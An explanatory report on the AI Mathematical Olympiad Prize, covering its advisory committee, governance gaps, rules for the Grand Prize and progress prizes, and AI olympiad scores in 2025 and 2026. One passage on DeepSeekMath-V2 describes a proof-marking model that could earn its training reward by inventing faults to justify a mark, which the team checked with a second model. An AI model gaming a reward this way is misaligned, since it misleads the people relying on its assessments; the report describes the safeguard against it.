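# The mathematicians who advise the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize

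## The prize, its advisers and what they can decide

The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize) is a $10 million fund for artificial intelligence that can solve hard competition mathematics. XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm headquartered in London, launched it in November 2023. The goal is a publicly shared AI model that performs at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly world contest for school students. In 2024 XTX appointed ten outside specialists to an advisory committee, among them the mathematicians Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers, Po-Shen Loh, Geoff Smith and Kevin Buzzard. It is hard to establish what the committee decides, because XTX has described its job in a single sentence.

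### The olympiad and the prize

Countries send teams of six students to the IMO, but the students compete individually for medals. They have six problems to solve, three on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day. An international jury picks the problems a few days beforehand from a shortlist of around thirty, submitted by mathematicians from around the world, according to Marić's *Formalizing IMO Problems and Solutions in Isabelle/HOL* (2020). Contestants must write proofs. Officials called coordinators mark each solution out of 7 and agree the scores with the team leaders. The maximum total is 42. When XTX Markets (2023) announced the prize, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that more than 600 students from over 110 countries take part and that typically one or two solve every problem.

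The mark needed for gold varies from year to year. In 2025 a contestant needed 35 points, or full marks on five problems, according to *Aristotle* (2025), a paper on an AI system that writes computer-checked proofs. In 2026 the cut-off was 29, as the software company Cline reported in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*. A score of 30 was therefore enough for gold in 2026 but would have been five points short in 2025.

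XTX split its fund between a Grand Prize and a series of progress prizes. The Grand Prize of $5 million goes to the first publicly shared model that enters an AIMO-approved competition and performs at a standard equivalent to an IMO gold medal. Up to $5 million more pays for the progress prizes, which are increasingly hard contests on Kaggle, a platform where teams compete to build machine-learning systems. More than 4,000 teams took part in 2026 and the prize paid out over $2.5 million, according to *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026), an event notice from Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII). In June 2026 AIMO Prize (2026) announced a further contest with six IMO-style problems, in which experts will mark the proofs.

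A model must be "publicly shared" to win. The first progress prize required more than an open-weight model, which is one whose trained parameters, the numbers it learns from its data, anyone can download and run. Under the terms in XTX Markets' *The Progress Prize*, a team also had to publish its code, methodology and data before it could collect any money. A company that keeps its model private cannot win, however well the model does. Jason Rute made this point about AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three problems from the 2024 IMO, in *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (2024), a thread on the forum of the Lean community. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line. AlphaProof worked in Lean, and two of the prize's advisers are closely involved with the language.

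XTX Markets stated in *About the Prize* that the AIMO Prize runs independently and is not formally part of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), though the firm hopes to work with IMO members in making awards. Separately, XTX Markets was the IMO's principal sponsor in 2019, 2024 and 2025.

### Two rounds of appointments

XTX named Tao, Gowers, Loh, Smith and Dan Roberts as the first five advisers in February 2024 (*AIMO Prize Appoints Advisory Committee Members*). On 26 April it added Buzzard, Leonardo de Moura, D. Sculley, Lester Mackey and Peter J. Liu (*$10 million Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize appoints further advisory committee members*, 2024).

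Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, competed in three IMOs, winning gold in the last, and later won the Fields Medal, one of the most prestigious awards in mathematics. Gowers, of the Collège de France in Paris, won IMO gold in 1981 and the Fields Medal in 1998. He also leads a research group on automatic theorem proving, which aims to get computers to find proofs on their own. The group concentrates on symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit logical statements, rather than on the language models that most people now associate with AI.

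Loh, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, won an IMO silver medal and then coached the United States team for a decade, during which it ranked first in the world four times. Smith was the IMO's elected president from 2014 to 2022 and chaired the United Kingdom Mathematics Trust when he was appointed. He also chairs a group of team leaders studying an expansion of the IMO curriculum, according to the IMO's *Ethics Committee* page.

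Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad with a perfect score in 1987. He now works on formal proof verification, and when he joined the committee he was about to lead a project to put a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and worked at Amazon Web Services. XTX introduced him and Buzzard as "prolific" mathematicians, but de Moura's field is automated reasoning, a branch of computer science. The machine-learning members were Roberts, an AI fellow at the investment firm Sequoia Capital and a researcher at MIT; Sculley, Kaggle's chief executive; Mackey of Microsoft Research; and Liu of Google DeepMind.

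In its launch release of 27 November 2023, XTX wrote that the committee was still "to be appointed", yet it quoted Smith as a committee member. XTX did not explain this, but presumably he had agreed to serve before anyone else. The release also quoted Tao, and on the same day the prize's website carried endorsements from Tao, de Moura and Buzzard, as David Renshaw noted in the Lean forum thread *AI Math Olympiad Prize* (2023). Four of the ten advisers were therefore publicly associated with the prize before XTX announced their appointments.

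### Advising, designing and deciding

XTX gave the same remit in both announcements. The committee "will support the development of the AIMO Prize", which includes advising on protocols and technical aspects and "designing the various competitions and prizes". XTX had described a stronger role at launch, when it said in *$10mn AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize Launches* that the committee would design the prizes. By February, design was listed with advice as one form of support. Neither description gives the advisers a vote on spending, a veto over the rules or the final say on a winner.

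Buzzard gave a different account of who had authority. On launch day, in the thread that Renshaw had opened, he wrote that his understanding from talking to XTX was that the firm would decide what counted as partial progress, which up to half of the fund rewards. He was passing on a conversation, he was not yet an adviser, and the committee did not yet exist except perhaps for Smith. But his information came from the firm funding the prize, and nothing in the later remit contradicts him. The two accounts are compatible if the committee draws up proposals and XTX accepts or rejects them. This is an inference, since XTX has not described the arrangement that way.

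The dates suggest that the committee played a modest part in the early decisions. XTX set the size of the fund, the gold-medal target and the requirement of public sharing at launch, before it had announced a committee. By then it was also answering detailed questions in an FAQ on XTX Markets' *Updates* page, which drew on queries emailed to the firm by 15 December 2023, though it warned that most of the answers were provisional. The first progress prize opened on 1 April 2024, and half of the advisers, including Buzzard, were announced more than three weeks later. Simon Coyle, XTX's head of philanthropy, said in the April release that the five newcomers were already contributing, so they may have helped informally before the announcement. But membership alone does not show that they helped design a contest that was already running.

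XTX also took advice from outside the committee. Joseph Myers, another participant in the Lean forum, wrote in November 2023 that he had briefly discussed the prize with the firm some weeks earlier. Afterwards he noted further matters the detailed rules would have to settle, including a limit on the length of solutions. An idea that later appears in the rules could therefore have come from several sources.

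A larger gap concerns the Grand Prize. Its terms depend on an "AIMO approved competition" and a performance "equivalent" to gold, so somebody has to approve the competition and judge whether a performance is equivalent. *About the Prize* sets out XTX's design principles, which call for an expert panel to grade the solutions. The principles do not assign the approval to the advisory committee or identify the committee as the panel.

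### The people who run the prize

A separate group has day-to-day authority over the prize. *Loh Appointed to Advisory Committee of $10M AIMO Prize*, by Heidi Opdyke of Carnegie Mellon, quoted the prize's director, Eoghan Flanagan, who looked forward to working with the advisers on "developing and growing the prize". Simon Frieder, a researcher at Oxford, has since become the prize's most visible official. *Open-Source AI4Math*, a notice for a gathering he hosted in 2026, gave his title as manager of the AI Math Olympiad, and NII introduced him that July as the main AIMO organiser. He has the same title in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a proposal for a related contest, where he sits on an "advisory board" and handles access to AIMO's models and data. That board is separate from the committee that XTX appointed in 2024.

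In November 2024 Rute described an amendment to the second progress prize that let the organisers admit new AI models case by case, with no exact criteria. These decisions mattered because the leading scores jumped when strong new models became available. In December Frieder reported in the same thread that "we" had vetted the notebook (the submitted program) of the winner of an early award before announcing the result. Neither man mentioned the advisory committee.

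Tao and Buzzard both took part in that discussion as members of the forum. Tao worked out that a computer could solve one of the published sample problems by brute force, with about seven million calculations. Buzzard read the top score off the public leaderboard with evident surprise, and later gave the permitted range of answers, qualifying it with "I believe". Both sound like interested onlookers, as might advisers who had to keep contest matters confidential, so the exchange is weak evidence of what they did in private.

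Writing the problems is another job. XTX promised at launch that the committee would include experienced Olympiad problem-setters. Its profiles of the ten members did not describe any of them that way, although Loh and Smith have spent many years around olympiads. Kaggle hosts the contests, and its private leaderboard determined how the top five teams in the first progress prize shared $253,952.

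Tao presented the first progress prize to the winners, Team Numina, at the IMO in Bath on 20 July 2024, according to XTX Markets' *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina* (2024). This ceremonial role is the clearest public act by an adviser. There is no known minute, vote or written recommendation by the committee as a body.

### Membership, pay and conflicts of interest

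Coyle said in April 2024 that the second round of appointments completed the committee. There is no known announcement of a later appointment or departure, but some of the ten members may have left. The most recent sign that a member was still serving is a post Buzzard wrote on 1 December 2025 in *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund* (2025), a Lean forum thread by a since-deleted user. He wrote "with my AIMO advisor hat on" that he would love to promote discussion of the prize there, but he held back because the forum was for Lean and the contest had nothing to do with it.

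It is not known whether the advisers are paid. XTX mentioned neither payment nor length of term in its two appointment announcements. On launch day Rute mentioned "paid roles" at the prize, and Renshaw supposed that whoever filled them would work out the missing details of the rules, but neither man said the roles were seats on the committee.

The announcements also contain no rule on conflicts of interest, and there is no known public rule elsewhere. Conflicts could arise from the advisers' jobs. Sculley ran the company that hosted the contests, which gave him a stake in their success but also made him an obvious person to consult about how to run them. Liu, Mackey and de Moura worked for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop AI. Contestants often build on models released by large companies, and in the second progress prize the organisers chose which of those models to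 allow. A written rule could settle whether an adviser may comment on his own employer's model, see the hidden problems in advance or help a competing team. There is no evidence that any adviser did these things. XTX listed these employers in 2024, and job changes since then could remove or create conflicts.

Some advisers also have ties to the sponsor, XTX. It directly supports the United Kingdom Mathematics Trust, which Smith chaired when he was appointed, and gives research grants to leading universities, where several of the advisers work. It was already the IMO's principal sponsor in 2019, before the prize existed. Nothing connects any of this funding to a seat on the committee or to any member's advice.

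## How a gold medal became a standard for machines

XTX Markets chose the gold medal as its target because, among people, winning one predicts later success in mathematics. In its description of the prize, the company put a gold medallist's chance of later winning a Fields Medal at 50 times that of the average person with a Cambridge doctorate. That figure describes teenagers who went on to study mathematics for years, so it is weak evidence about the prospects of a machine with the same score. But the medal is a well-known goal with an established marking system. To apply it to a machine, XTX had to specify what the machine reads, what it submits and who judges the result.

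The firm proposed three "initial design principles". Models must take in problems in the same format as human contestants and produce solutions that people can read, so that an expert panel can grade them by standard Olympiad criteria. The Grand Prize goes to a performance equivalent to an IMO gold medal in an AIMO-approved competition. Participants must also follow AIMO's "public sharing protocol" before receiving the prize.

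On launch day in November 2023, Renshaw quoted the rule on format and marking from the prize's website, and Rute asked what the sharing protocol was. XTX therefore had an outline of both the rule and the protocol before it announced its advisory committee, although some of the advisers may have commented on it privately.

### Format, marking and the gold standard

The rule on format excludes a system that needs people to translate the problems first. Rute pointed out that AlphaProof needed this in 2024, when humans put the IMO problems into Lean. A model that produces only Lean code would also fail, because its solutions would not be readable in the ordinary way. A model that gives only answers would fail too. Buzzard wrote in the same thread that he would "happily give 0 points" to someone who stated the right value without a proof.

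Olympiad marking can be strict about small steps. Myers recalled that contestants could lose a point on problem 2 of the 2002 IMO if they did not explain why an angle condition gave the centre of a triangle's inscribed circle and not the centre of one of the circles that touch the triangle from outside. XTX's principles adopt these criteria but don't specify who would sit on the panel or whether a model may submit the best of many attempts.

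The competition must be approved, so tests that a company runs on its own model do not count. It is less clear which competitions would qualify. In 2023, Buzzard expected that XTX would "probably" persuade the IMO's organisers to mark a couple of computer entries, but no such arrangement is known under the AIMO Prize.

"Equivalent" to gold is vague too. The IMO sets its gold cut-off each year from the contestants' results, so the mark could fall from 35 in 2025 to 29 in 2026. A competition with new problems and no human entrants would have no such results, so its organisers would have to choose a mark themselves, presumably after asking experts how hard the problems were.

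### Ordinary language or Lean

The IMO Grand Challenge, an earlier project led by the AI researcher Daniel Selsam, also called for an AI that could win gold, but the AI would receive each problem as a formal statement in Lean and return a proof for Lean to check. The check had to finish within ten minutes, roughly the time a human judge spends on a solution. The AI would have 4.5 hours for each set of three problems, with no limit on computing power, and could not earn partial credit.

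The project's website originally gave its aim as "to eliminate the need for human judges". Commelin quoted this in *F2F* (2019), a thread on the Lean forum, and objected, not too seriously, that judges would then be unable to say why they should trust Lean's solution. The project never got beyond preliminary rules. Buzzard called it "basically an inactive idea" in 2024, and said Selsam had lost interest after becoming convinced that informal mathematics, written in ordinary language, was the way forward.

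Buzzard works on Lean, but he also favoured ordinary language for the contest because some problems are hard to pose formally. Two of the three problems on the first day of the 2023 IMO asked contestants to determine a set rather than prove a given statement, a kind of problem he had "never figured out how to formalise".

Problem 1 from that day shows the difficulty. It asked for all composite numbers *n* whose divisors, listed in increasing order, each divide the sum of the next two. The answer is all powers of primes from the square upwards (4, 8, 9, 16, 25 and so on). If the formal version asked only for a set and a proof that it is the right one, a machine could reply with "the set of all composite numbers that have this property", which is correct by definition but doesn't solve the problem. A human marker would easily recognise that reply as a restatement of the question. Writing the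 real answer into the formal statement would rule out such replies, but it would also give away half of the solution.

Miroslav Olšák, another participant in the thread, suggested two ways round the problem. A person could check the answer while a computer verified the proof, or the organisers could list the operations an answer to each problem may use, which in this case would include arithmetic, comparison and prime factorisation. Buzzard was not persuaded, and replied that the choice was to "contort ourselves into a convoluted position" or just ask for a solution in natural language.

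Olšák's first suggestion has since proved workable. By 2025 Myers had drawn up conventions for stating IMO problems in Lean, under which a "determine" problem has one gap for the answer and another for the proof. Myers wrote in *Suggested formalization conventions* (2025) that automated marking would probably still involve a human inspecting the answer. All five non-geometry problems in 2025 were of this type, according to Myers's *IMO 2025 problem statements* (2025), so the issue affects a large part of the contest. Buzzard's objection therefore doesn't rule out a formal contest, but the usual remedy requires a human judge, which the Grand Challenge was meant to avoid.

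Ordinary language also has a drawback, because somebody has to find the mistakes. Myers argued that formal proof should be the "gold standard" for assessing AI, since language models often guess the right answer and support it with plausible but fatally flawed reasoning. His main concern was research, where a person might otherwise have to check a claimed proof of ten thousand pages, whereas competent markers can probably handle six olympiad problems.

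XTX's rule does not ban Lean. A model could read a problem in English, test its reasoning in Lean and then write its solution in English. Renshaw thought formal methods were still the best way to reach the goal. Rute saw a further advantage, which is that the system can stop searching once Lean accepts a proof.

### Length, time and computing power

Olšák also pointed out that a program can write much more in four and a half hours than a person can, and that, as he understood the IMO's rules, markers must accept a correct solution of any length. Renshaw replied that a human grader would not accept an enormous proof. Olšák disagreed about the IMO, but thought an exception for machines would be reasonable if the organisers defined "enormous".

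Myers has marked IMO problems as a coordinator and chaired the contest's Problem Selection Committee, a role he mentions in *IMO Lean formalization conventions*. After talking to XTX, he brought up a length limit that would have spared coordinators from reading "1000-page claimed proofs". He wrote that such proofs have a legitimate place in mathematics but are far longer than anything a contestant could produce in the time allowed.

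Myers thought markers should still do some tedious work. Coordinators already have to read the 20 pages of algebra that contestants occasionally hand in, and he suggested paying them to do the same for machines. He noted that they could use computer algebra to help. This would deal with Olšák's complaint that he would have little motivation to check 20 pages of geometrical calculation. There is no known length limit for the Grand Prize.

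The limits on time and computing power are also unclear. Rute asked on launch day how many resources a model could use. The question became more pressing in July 2024, when Google DeepMind announced that its systems had reached silver-medal standard but had needed up to three days for a problem. In Wieser's thread *IMO results from Google DeepMind* (2024), Buzzard asked whether one could claim a medal on those terms and added that the students would also have solved far more problems in three days.

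The 29 February 2024 version of XTX Markets' FAQ was provisional, so it could not have settled the rules on time and computing power for the Grand Prize. No final rule on either is known.

### What counts as public sharing

There is no known final text of the sharing protocol either, so the best guide is what AIMO has required in its other contests. Under XTX Markets' terms for the first progress prize, a company that released an open-weight model but kept its training data private would not qualify. The June 2026 contest is stricter about which models entrants can start from, allowing only base models from the OLMo, SmolLM and Apertus families, whose developers publish their training data and code along with the parameters. Neither set of terms necessarily applies to the Grand Prize.

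The IMO Grand Challenge required an AI to be open source, easy to reproduce and public before the first day of the olympiad, so that nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems. XTX asks only that participants meet its sharing rules by the time of the award. A company could therefore enter a private model and publish it only after learning that it had won.

On launch day, Rute wrote that a technology company might win gold with proprietary components, and that other teams would then rush to reproduce the result publicly for the money. Renshaw said this "sounds like a good outcome". Rute also worried that such a large prize would discourage teams from sharing partial results. Buzzard replied that current and former DeepMind staff had told him this was already happening a lot.

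### Gold scores in 2025 and 2026

The first half of Rute's prediction came true in July 2025. Models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six IMO problems in ordinary language, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). Each scored 35, exactly the cut-off for gold, as *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) noted. OpenAI said its model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools. Both companies' solutions were close to the format XTX asks for, but their models were closed and had not entered an AIMO-approved competition. The start-up Harmonic posted Lean proofs of five problems, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed*. Under XTX's rules, these proofs would also have needed a readable version.

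The scores also show how much a gold medal depends on the year's problems. *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, by the research group Epoch AI, argued that the 2025 contest left little room to demonstrate progress, because publicly available models could already solve some medium-difficulty problems and the experimental models failed on the hardest one. In 2024, AlphaProof solved a problem rated 40 on MOHS, a scale of olympiad difficulty, but Google's overall score was high enough only for silver. A model can therefore reach gold without solving a problem as hard as one that a silver-level system has solved.

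In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a gold-level score for an open-weight model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) described how the company trained the model both to write proofs and to mark them. The marker gave 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The marker could have earned its training reward by predicting the right mark and inventing faults to justify it, so the team trained another model to check that the faults were real.

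DeepSeek then used a great deal of computing power on each problem. The system began with 64 proofs and marked each of them 64 times. It kept the 64 best, paired each with eight critiques and wrote a new proof from every pair, which produced 512 new proofs per round. It stopped after 16 rounds, or sooner if a proof passed all 64 checks, so a single problem could require more than 8,000 proofs. Mathematical experts assessed the highest-scoring proofs and accepted five of the six, equivalent to 35 points.

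DeepSeek released the model's 685 billion parameters under the permissive Apache 2 licence, as Willison noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2* (2025), sharing much more with the public than Google or OpenAI did. But the score came from DeepSeek's own test, months after the olympiad, rather than from an AIMO-approved competition. A rule on computing power would matter because DeepSeek's system could choose from thousands of solutions, while a student submits only one.

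AI systems reached full marks in July 2026. The Chinese social media company RedNote (Xiaohongshu) scored all 42 points with its model dots-note-3.0. It promised to make the model open source "in the near future", Chen reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026). A Huawei system also got a perfect score, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). In Cline's test on the same problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 41.

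Cline's more relevant result for the AIMO Prize was a score of 30, one point above the cut-off for gold, by DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, in a run that cost 12 cents. The test was generous in that Cline made several attempts with each model and kept the best score on each problem. AI models marked the proofs without knowing which model had written each one. DeepSeek V4 Flash got full marks on three problems and nine points of partial credit on the other three. If the markers had been two points harsher, it would have missed gold. It would have scored only 21 under the IMO Grand Challenge's rule against partial credit.

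None of these results is enough to win the Grand Prize, because a high score on IMO problems meets only some of the conditions. The model's developers must also enter an approved competition, have an expert panel accept the solutions and satisfy the sharing protocol. A third party's test of a downloaded model meets none of these further conditions, even if the marks are right. RedNote could remove one obstacle by releasing its model, but the others would remain.

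### The Grand Prize in December 2026

No one is known to have won the $5 million Grand Prize as of December 2026. In July, NII put the year's prizes at over $2.5 million, a total that probably did not include the Grand Prize. No date is known for a competition in which a model could win it.

At launch, XTX Markets offered the money to the first "publicly-shared" model to reach the standard. Its later description offers the money to the first AI model to reach it and makes public sharing a separate condition of eligibility. Both versions require a winner to share its model, but the later one is clearer that sharing can follow the contest.

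The June 2026 contest comes closest to the original principles, with IMO-style problems and proofs marked by experts, but AIMO Prize did not announce it as a Grand Prize competition. Open-weight models now score around the gold cut-off, so the main thing missing may be an approved competition for them to enter, although a rule admitting only fully open models would make the task harder.

No known document records the advisory committee approving a Grand Prize competition, defining what counts as "equivalent" to gold, or ruling on any of the scores from 2025 and 2026. The advisers may have discussed these matters with XTX in private, since their role includes helping to design the prizes.

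## The contest problems and what the scores showed

The Grand Prize requires full solutions, but the three progress prizes accepted only a numerical answer to each problem. A computer could mark these answers instantly, and no expert had to read a proof. However, a program can reach the right number without the reasoning that an olympiad marker would look for.

### How a progress prize works

A team submits a program, and Kaggle runs it on problems that the team cannot see. Each contest had 100 problems, split equally between the public and private leaderboards. Teams learn their public scores while the contest is open and can use them to choose between versions of a program. After many attempts, the version with the best public score may be one that happened to do well on those 50 problems. The private leaderboard corrects for this because the organisers use it only once, to decide the prizes.

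The organisers used new problems to avoid contamination. In *SOTAのさらに先へ*, a talk about the Japanese company Sakana AI's AIMO3 entry, Yoshihara (2026) explained why older problems were of little use. The team started from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that scored about 98% on the 2025 AIME, an American school contest. That score left almost no room to measure improvement, and the team worried that the model had seen published problems in training. It therefore assembled 285 problems of its own, on which the model averaged 73%. The team chose these problems to be hard, so the drop does not show how much contamination had inflated the AIME score.

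According to *Data Understanding*, an entrant's notes on the contest, teams in AIMO1 had to give the remainder of each answer after division by 1,000. Answers therefore ran from 0 to 999, and a blind guess had one chance in 1,000 of being right. AIMO2 seems to have kept this range, but AIMO3 widened it to 0 to 99,999, which cut the chance to one in 100,000. Even in AIMO1, blind guessing would have earned an average of only 0.05 points over 50 problems. An educated guess, based on small cases or a pattern, is much more likely to succeed.

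Programs were also limited to five hours, or an average of six minutes per problem, on four NVIDIA L4 chips in AIMO2 and on a single, more powerful H100 in AIMO3. Under XTX Markets' terms, AIMO1 winners had to publish their model's parameters along with the rest of their work.

The organisers are not known to have publicly named the people who wrote and checked the hidden problems. No known document shows that the advisory committee took part, although its remit to help design the competitions could have included this work. In the announcement of AIMO2, which Rute quoted, the organisers promised "AI hard" problems that would require "mathematical reasoning, rather than brute force calculations or guesswork".

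### The airlines of Dodola island

One of the ten sample problems for AIMO2 concerns three airlines that fly from Dodola island, the first every 100 days, the second every 120 and the third every 150. The task is to find the largest number *d* for which there will always be *d* consecutive days without a flight, whichever days the airlines start on. The answer is 79.

The first half of a proof shows that every timetable contains a gap of at least 79 days. Each departure of the second airline comes 20 days later in the first airline's 100-day cycle than the one before, so one in five falls 0 to 19 days after a departure of the first airline. Let *b* be that delay, and number the days so that this departure of the first airline is on day 200. The first airline then flies on days 0, 100, 200 and 300, and the second on days 80 + *b* and 200 + *b*.

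Together, these two airlines leave gaps from day 0 to day 80 + *b*, from day 100 to day 200, and from day 200 + *b* to day 300. Each contains at least 79 days without a flight. To interrupt all three gaps, the third airline would need three departures after day 0 and before day 300. But its departures are 150 days apart, so three of them span 300 days and cannot fit, which means at least one gap remains uninterrupted.

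The other half of the proof is a timetable with no gap longer than 79 days. If the airlines start on days 0, 80 and 120 respectively, the pattern repeats every 600 days and successive departures are at most 80 days apart, with at most 79 free days between them. So 79 is the largest number of consecutive free days that can be guaranteed.

A program can get 79 without either half of this argument. It can fix the first airline's timetable, try all 18,000 combinations of starting days for the other two, and look through the 600-day cycle each time. This takes about 11 million simple checks, which a computer can do in seconds. Tao had made a similar estimate for one of the samples. If the code is right, the search establishes the answer, but "AI hard" was meant to exclude this sort of brute force. A less careful program could get the same point by finding the timetable above and assuming that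 no better one exists.

The marking can also be too harsh. A program might find the whole proof but answer 80 because it counted the days from one flight to the next instead of the free days between them. An olympiad marker would probably deduct a point, while Kaggle's computer would give it no points.

Changing a problem and checking whether the model still solves it can give more information than a bare number. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* does this with another AIMO2 sample, about a triangle and a circle. Its organisers replaced the three side lengths with variables and wrote a short program to calculate the right answer for new lengths. If a model solves the original but gets most of the variants wrong, they classify its success as not robust. They reported that such changes could systematically mislead strong models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro.

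A model that had only memorised an answer would fail this test, but one that calculates by brute force could pass. Entrants have to predict the test's result from a model's internal workings. In early trials, a simple method was right up to 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The challenge's workshop is due on 11 December 2026.

### Voting in AIMO1 and AIMO2

AIMO1 ran from 1 April to 27 June 2024. AIhub, a website on AI research, compared its problems to those of the AMC12 and AIME, exams used early in choosing the United States IMO team. XTX Markets reported that 1,161 teams entered. Team Numina won $131,072 with 29 correct answers out of 50.

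Numina had an unusually large lead of seven answers. The second team had 22, the next two had 21 and the eight after that had 20, according to *[Day25]誰說打kaggle比賽一定要訓練模型？* (2024), a Taiwanese tutorial on the contest. Luck can easily account for a difference of one or two answers, but it is a poor explanation for a lead of seven when the next eleven teams were so close together.

Numina's program made 48 attempts at each problem and chose the answer by vote, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on an AIMO3 entry. Voting works when a model's most common answer is the right one, because the right answer then outvotes the scattered wrong ones. When a wrong answer is more common, extra attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time. In 20 independent attempts it has a 99.9%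 chance of producing the right answer at least once, but the vote will usually go to the wrong one.

AIMO2, which opened in October 2024, raised the difficulty to the level of national olympiads and attracted about 2,000 teams. NVIDIA's team, NemoSkills, won $262,144 with a score of 34 out of 50, though another team led the public leaderboard. NemoSkills trained its model on 540,000 problems and used a method called GenSelect, in which a model compares several solutions and chooses the best, instead of relying on a vote alone. NVIDIA's *Math Test?* described how the team's public score stopped improving in the final days before the team rose to first place on the private problems.

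The rise from 29 to 34 understates the progress, since the problems had become harder. No one can say by how much, because the two contests shared no hidden problems and allowed different models.

### The experiment with o3-preview

In 2025 OpenAI's o3-preview, a closed model, attempted the 50 problems from AIMO2's public leaderboard. It got 43, 46 and then 47 right as its computing power increased. The model also ranked its possible answers, and it would have scored 50 if second choices had counted. The two best open entries each scored 35 on the same problems, using stronger hardware than the contest allowed.

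The gap of 12 answers at the highest level is too wide to be chance, and the limits of the contest hardware don't explain it either, since the open entries had been given more hardware than that. But the comparison doesn't isolate the quality of the models, because o3-preview was not held to the same computing budget. The score of 50 also requires someone who knows the answers to decide when to accept the second choice.

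The roughly 2,000 teams in AIMO2 together solved 47 of these 50 problems, counting a problem as solved if at least one team got it right. This equals o3-preview's best score, but no single team's program solved all 47. Getting that score from the teams' answers would require knowing which team to trust on each problem. A large enough group can also reach a high combined total by guessing. If answers ranged from 0 to 999 and each of 2,000 teams guessed once at random on each problem, there would be an 86% chance that at least one team got any given problem right, and the teams would be expected to solve about 43 of the 50 between them. The real teams did more than guess, but their combined total is little evidence of how close any one of them came to o3-preview.

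These scores are now old, since RedNote's model earned full marks at the IMO itself in July 2026, as Chen reported.

### AIMO3 and the role of luck

AIMO3 covered problems from national-olympiad to IMO level and drew more than 4,000 teams. The leading public score had already reached 38 by 1 December 2025, and *Model Capability Dominates* reported a top leaderboard score of 46 the following March. The paper compared 46 with the winning scores of 29 and 34 from the earlier rounds, but the comparison is uneven because 46 was not a final result.

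The entry described in *Model Capability Dominates*, the paper's own, scored 42 with an off-the-shelf model, no extra training and only eight attempts per problem. The paper concluded that the choice of model now mattered far more than clever ways of using it. The Sakana AI team's experience supports this. Yoshihara reported that training gpt-oss-120b on about 22,000 worked solutions raised its average on the team's test problems by less than one percentage point, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 92% to 91%. The training had made the model slightly more reliable but had not enabled it to solve a wider range of problems.

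Choosing between attempts was still the main difficulty. In the talk *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify*, Nakago (2026), another member of the Sakana team, said that an open model could reach 47 out of 50 if a problem counted as solved when any of 20 attempts was right. No team reached 47 under the contest's actual rules.

Luck also affected the final ranking, and Nakago traced much of it to the way programs had to manage their time. They received the problems one by one in random order, so they had to decide how much of the five hours to spend on each without seeing later ones. A cautious program's score was higher on average and varied less from run to run. A riskier program, which gave up early on hard problems and relied on its first few attempts being right, had a lower average but occasionally did very well.

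With thousands of teams and only a few prizes, winning depends on an occasional excellent run. In Nakago's simulation, if 200 teams entered the risky kind of program, about four would score 45, and the steadier program would have almost no chance of beating them all. Nakago suggested showing programs all the problems at the start. The organisers ran each entry twice and averaged the scores, which reduces the effect of luck but does not remove it, so the AIMO3 ranking is a poor guide to which of the leading programs was best. Luck cannot, however, account for the high scores across the field.

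Entrants and hosts did not name the winner in their later accounts, but the winning score was presumably at least 41.5, and it was below 47. Sakana's team scored 43 on the public leaderboard and 41.5 on the private one. NII called it "highly-ranked", and Nakago discussed why a different kind of program had won.

### The bonus for 47 answers

XTX reserved most of the money in AIMO1, $794,624, for the first team to get at least 47 out of 50 on both leaderboards. It said the money would roll over if no one won it, and no one came near that score. By AIMO3 the bonus had grown to $1,589,248, according to Deleted User 968128 in the Lean forum. This is exactly double, so the prize must have added the same amount to the unclaimed money.

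If no team reached 47 in AIMO3, the bonus was not paid, which is hard to reconcile with NII's statement that the prize "awarded over $2.5M" in 2026. The website of the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* listed the year's prizes as $2.2 million, or only about $600,000 without the bonus. NII also mentioned two side awards, the MathCorpus Prize and the ProofPilot Prize, but they would have had to total about $1.9 million to make up the difference.

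More likely, NII counted the money on offer, including the bonus, and added about $300,000 for the side awards. There is no known list of payments to settle this, so for now $2.5 million is better read as the prize money offered than as the amount teams received.

### From numbers to proofs

Experts mark the proofs in the contest that AIMO Prize announced in June 2026, which removes the main weakness of the earlier rounds. On the Dodola problem, for instance, they could see whether an entry had justified both halves of the answer. The contest has only six problems, so a single misjudged proof matters much more than one wrong answer out of 50. The organisers also invited people to discuss the models' solutions on Kaggle during the contest.

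No detailed rules, results or markers' names are known, so it is unclear whether any of the advisers took part. Yi-Chia Chen of Waseda University had won the ProofPilot Prize by 21 July. The prize's name suggests a connection with the proof contest, but NII did not say there was one.

NVIDIA officially entered its Nemotron system in the 2026 IMO. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reported that the IMO's own graders gave it 30 out of 42, one point above the cut-off for gold. NVIDIA's automated checkers had given it a higher score, entirely because they gave more credit to its proofs for problems 3 and 6, which earned only one point each from the graders. Human marking is worth the effort because, when a score is this close to the cut-off, a small error can decide whether a system gets gold.

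Proofs also take far more computing power. Nemotron used up to 1,464 hours of chip time to find its six submissions, or 244 hours per problem. AIMO3 allowed an average of six minutes per problem on one chip of an older type. A model with that limit might well be able to start an IMO problem but run out of time before it produced a proof that a marker would accept.

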